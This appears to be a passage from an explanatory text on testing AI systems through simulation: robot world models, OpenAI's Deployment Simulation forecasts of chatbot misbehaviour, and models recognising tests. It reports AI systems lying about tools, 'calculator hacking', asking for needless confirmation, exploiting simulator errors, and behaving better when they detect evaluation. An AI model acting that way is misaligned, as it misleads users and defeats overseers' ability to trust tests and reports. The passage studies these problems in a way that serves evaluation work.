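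In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on DROID, a large set of recordings of robots handling objects. The model predicts what the robot's three cameras will show after each action. To test a policy, the researchers started from the first images of a real trial in RoboArena, a benchmark that uses the same robot setup. For 30 simulated seconds, the policy chose actions based on the latest images, and the model generated the images that followed. GPT-4o then scored the simulated trial from 0 to 5 based on frames from the video.

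The researchers generated 4,186 of these runs with eight policies, which took about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. The policies' scores in these runs correlated at 0.989 with their scores on RoboArena's real-world leaderboard, and the rank correlation was 0.970. Even with only eight policies, the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation is 0.94 to 0.998, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

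A bigger concern is that the result may not hold for other policies. All eight were publicly released, general-purpose policies that run on the kind of robot in the recordings. A new policy that moves in unfamiliar ways could create situations the world model has no data on. A policy that developers trained or selected by its RoboWorld score may also exploit simulation errors, as Habitat's agents did.

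The agreement could also fail in a more specific way because of how runs are scored. When the robot touches an object, the world model often makes the object dissolve or change shape. GPT-4o still gives such a run 3 or 4 points for reaching the right object, so that the policy isn't blamed for the world model's error. The score therefore partly measures reaching, which seems to have risen with overall ability across these eight policies. A policy that reaches well but grips badly could score high in RoboWorld and still drop objects in the real world. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901, with a confidence interval from about 0.54 to 0.98.

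The judge, GPT-4o, was also lenient. In a manual check of about 100 runs, it scored about one point higher than people did on average, and it sometimes reported success in videos where almost nothing had moved. As with Simulator 1, a high correlation can't rule out this error.

The researchers also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, an operating room and a mine tunnel. The policies' scores in these simulated scenes correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method could test robots for such places. But nobody ran the robots in a spacecraft or a mine. The leaderboard comes from trials in ordinary settings, so the result shows that the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking. If working in a real mine would change the ranking, an accurate simulation of a mine should agree less well with that leaderboard.

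*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of policy at several stages of training, running each from the same 20 starting positions in the world model and on a real robot. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks, but on three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation. The researchers say the simulator can still identify the better of two policies when the difference is large. However, they took the starting positions from the world model's training distribution, where the model should be most accurate.

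Developers can't judge a world model by how good its videos look, either. Ma and colleagues had people rate generated runs mainly by whether they ended in success or failure as the real ones did, then compared the ratings with automatic measures of video quality. Background steadiness correlated at −0.45 with the ratings, because a model can score well on it by generating a still picture and ignoring the robot's actions. Errors also build up in long runs, since each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a coherent video from a consistent underlying world. For example, a mug could pass behind the robot's arm and come out with a different handle without any visible jump between frames.

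### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can test a new model on real conversations. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced a method for this called Deployment Simulation. The technical paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports favourable and unfavourable results in detail. But OpenAI is evaluating its own method on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the conversations are private.

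The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each one. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for known kinds. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real replies and compare the rates.

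The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information before the analysis. They excluded business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so the results don't describe those uses.

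For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 involving forbidden content and 9 involving conduct such as lying about tools. They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After improving the simulation, they registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The analyses of the earlier releases were retrospective.

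#### Direction of change

The main comparison was between Deployment Simulation and OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

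The advantage rests on only a few cases. The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases. Three of those five concern extremist content, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so the challenging-prompt test predicted no change. Only four of the 13 come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecasts. Over all 27 changes, including small ones, the score was 20 to 16.

A simulation can predict well whether a rate will rise or fall even if its estimates of the rate are wrong, because a constant error cancels out when researchers compare two simulated models. For example, the simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. Each forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. The researchers could have estimated this factor from the first two releases and used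 it to correct the third forecast to about 68.

#### Rates

For rare behaviour, a difference in percentage points is hard to interpret, so Williams and colleagues mostly measure error as a ratio. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5, which was the median error in OpenAI's summary. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

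| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast predicted the threefold increase in lying about tools almost exactly. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low, suggesting that the problem was nearly gone when the real rate had tripled.

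Over three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which kinds are usually common would also get a high correlation.

A harder test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that every rate stays as it was for GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it did not beat this assumption on the preregistered average over all 20 (p = 0.66). The researchers point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These cases matter most for a release. But selecting cases with large changes puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, and developers can't tell in advance which rates will change that much.

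The researchers' method estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did for 6 of 9 kinds of content (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. That correction made Challenging Prompts stronger and lowered the count from 8 of 9 to 6. They also corrected a copying error that had favoured their method in the comparison against a forecast of no change.

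#### Where the errors came from

After the release, the researchers could separate two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Let F be the forecast, from GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, let S be the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and let P be the real rate. Then

F/P = (F/S) × (S/P).

The first ratio reflects changes in what users say. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the real service, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two ratios can offset each other, as when one is 2 and the other is one half.

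The largest errors came mainly from the second ratio. With a perfect copy of the service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service, a problem they say they have since fixed. Developers can repair their software more easily than they can predict what users will do. Rates also varied a good deal from week to week under the same model, so the researchers suggest replaying only the latest conversations. OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

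#### Replies that depend on tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task, and the files will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to prevent.

The researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to coding agents. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then compared the real continuation with the simulated one and guessed which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5 percent of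 the time when it had them, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

The simulated responses looked realistic to one judge, but that judge and the tool simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in deployment. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

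#### Public conversations

Outside researchers can try the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these. Forecasts based on the answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

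The average hides a large difference between types of behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, a test built on invented conversations (rank correlation 0.973 across the 11 models in both rankings). Because Petri targets serious misconduct, they wonder whether both tests mainly measure general quality. Nobody compared either ranking with the other companies' real conversations, so the correlation shows only that the two tests agree.

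#### Limits of replaying an older model's conversations

The users in these conversations were responding to the old model. If the new one is better at planning holidays or writing software, people will ask it for things that don't appear in the old conversations. The method also simulates only one reply, so it can't show a user getting angry at the new model's answer or a small mistake growing over ten messages. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. They warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

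Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools both in the simulation and in real use, the forecast looks accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rates. The remedy for this small case of simulation circularity is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions. To detect misconduct such as concealing uncertainty, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, so they may miss such misconduct if future models reason less openly.

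The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has barely been tested, because OpenAI knows of only one new kind that appeared in ChatGPT during these releases, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The researchers say the audit would have found it before release, but they ran the audit after release.

### How often a failure occurs and whether it can

Deployment Simulation and Challenging Prompts sometimes gave opposite results, and both could be correct. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of challenging prompts about violent crime that got an unsafe reply rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. In real use, unsafe replies of this kind fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 may have been easier to deliberately push into an unsafe reply, but less likely to give one in ordinary conversations.

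A representative test, which samples cases as they occur in use, estimates how often a system fails, while an adversarial test shows which failures are possible. Developers make mistakes when they treat one kind of result as the other. The 4.1 percent, like Bloom's elicitation rates, is not a forecast for ordinary users. And by the rule of three, a failure that never appears in a million ordinary conversations could still occur up to three times per million, or 30 times a day in a service with ten million conversations a day.

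OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and that it complements adversarial testing rather than replacing it. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. If the disaster is bad enough, developers need to know it is possible long before they can measure its frequency. An attacker can also make a rare failure common, as happened in the attack on KataGo.

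Importance sampling could connect the two kinds of test, and replayed conversations can help supply the real frequencies it needs. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for future versions of their method. This still wouldn't cover dangers from a new ability that no earlier user had a reason to try.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently during a test because it recognises the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests, turned the emissions controls fully on during them, and reduced the controls on the road. Even perfect laboratory measurements of the exhaust could therefore have revealed little about emissions in ordinary driving.

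Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made cars behave differently during tests, but a language model could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and during training a model could learn to behave better when it recognizes a test. This problem is separate from simulator inaccuracy. For example, a simulated shop might reproduce customers and stock records faithfully but use obviously invented names, which don't affect the task but reveal that it is a test.

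Williams and colleagues showed conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation came from a test or from real use.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% |
| Conventional tests (six groups) | 98.9–100% |

The copies seem to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution". The replayed conversations lack these signs because real people wrote the messages. Some of the 5.4 percent came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

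A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In 26.8 percent of runs across a group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent in real use and 0.007 percent in the simulation. Most of the mentions in the scheming tests came from a single test about sabotaging safety research, and many of the others had none. The study doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have behaved worse if it had not noticed. Newer models may also detect signs of testing that GPT-5.2 missed in replayed conversations, perhaps because the earlier replies are in another model's style.

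*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats testing and deployment as two regimes and defines "regime leakage" as any information that lets a system tell them apart. A system with no such information can't behave well in one regime and badly in the other, because it has nothing to base the difference on. The more of this information there is in the parts of the network that guide its decisions, the larger the difference can be. The analysis gives only an upper limit on how far test results could mislead, so the actual effect may be smaller.

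Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test will both pass them all, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The second model is a countermodel to the developers' conclusion.

Developers can try to make tests look more like real use, or make the model less sensitive to the difference. Santos-Grueiro trained models to ignore cues that distinguish tests from real use, which reduced several kinds of test-dependent misbehaviour set up for the experiments. The effect varied between models, and in some cases the misbehaviour came back as training pressure increased. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and doesn't claim that the training can guarantee consistent behaviour.

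### Staged release and monitoring

Real use is the only condition developers don't have to simulate. In a staged release, they give a new system to a small share of users, compare its failure rates with the forecast, and release it to more users only if the two agree. They can keep monitoring it the same way afterwards.

The calculator-hacking forecast shows how quickly a limited release can expose an error. Suppose a developer expects 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and grades the first 100,000 replies after a limited release. At the real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, the developer would find about 35 cases. If the forecast were right, the chance of finding ten or more would be roughly one in 80,000. The developer would know the forecast was wrong while most users still had the old model.

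Developers benefit from deciding in advance what result will stop the release, because a company that has announced a product will be tempted to explain away a bad result. They also need a way to return to the old system. Switching back is an easy fix for a chatbot's bad replies, but it may not undo payments the chatbot has made or recover files it has deleted, so developers might limit the new system's permissions in the first stage. In the warehouse, the engineers could run one robot at half speed in an aisle without people.

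Early results can still mislead. The first users are often volunteers or enthusiasts, who may be more patient than later ones. People who want to misuse the system may wait until it is widely available. A small first stage will also probably miss very rare failures, and any failures it reveals will affect real people. Developers should therefore use the first stage to check a system they already have good reason to trust.

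A trial also covers only the conditions that occur during it, so the warehouse engineers would learn nothing new about wet floors from a month without rain.
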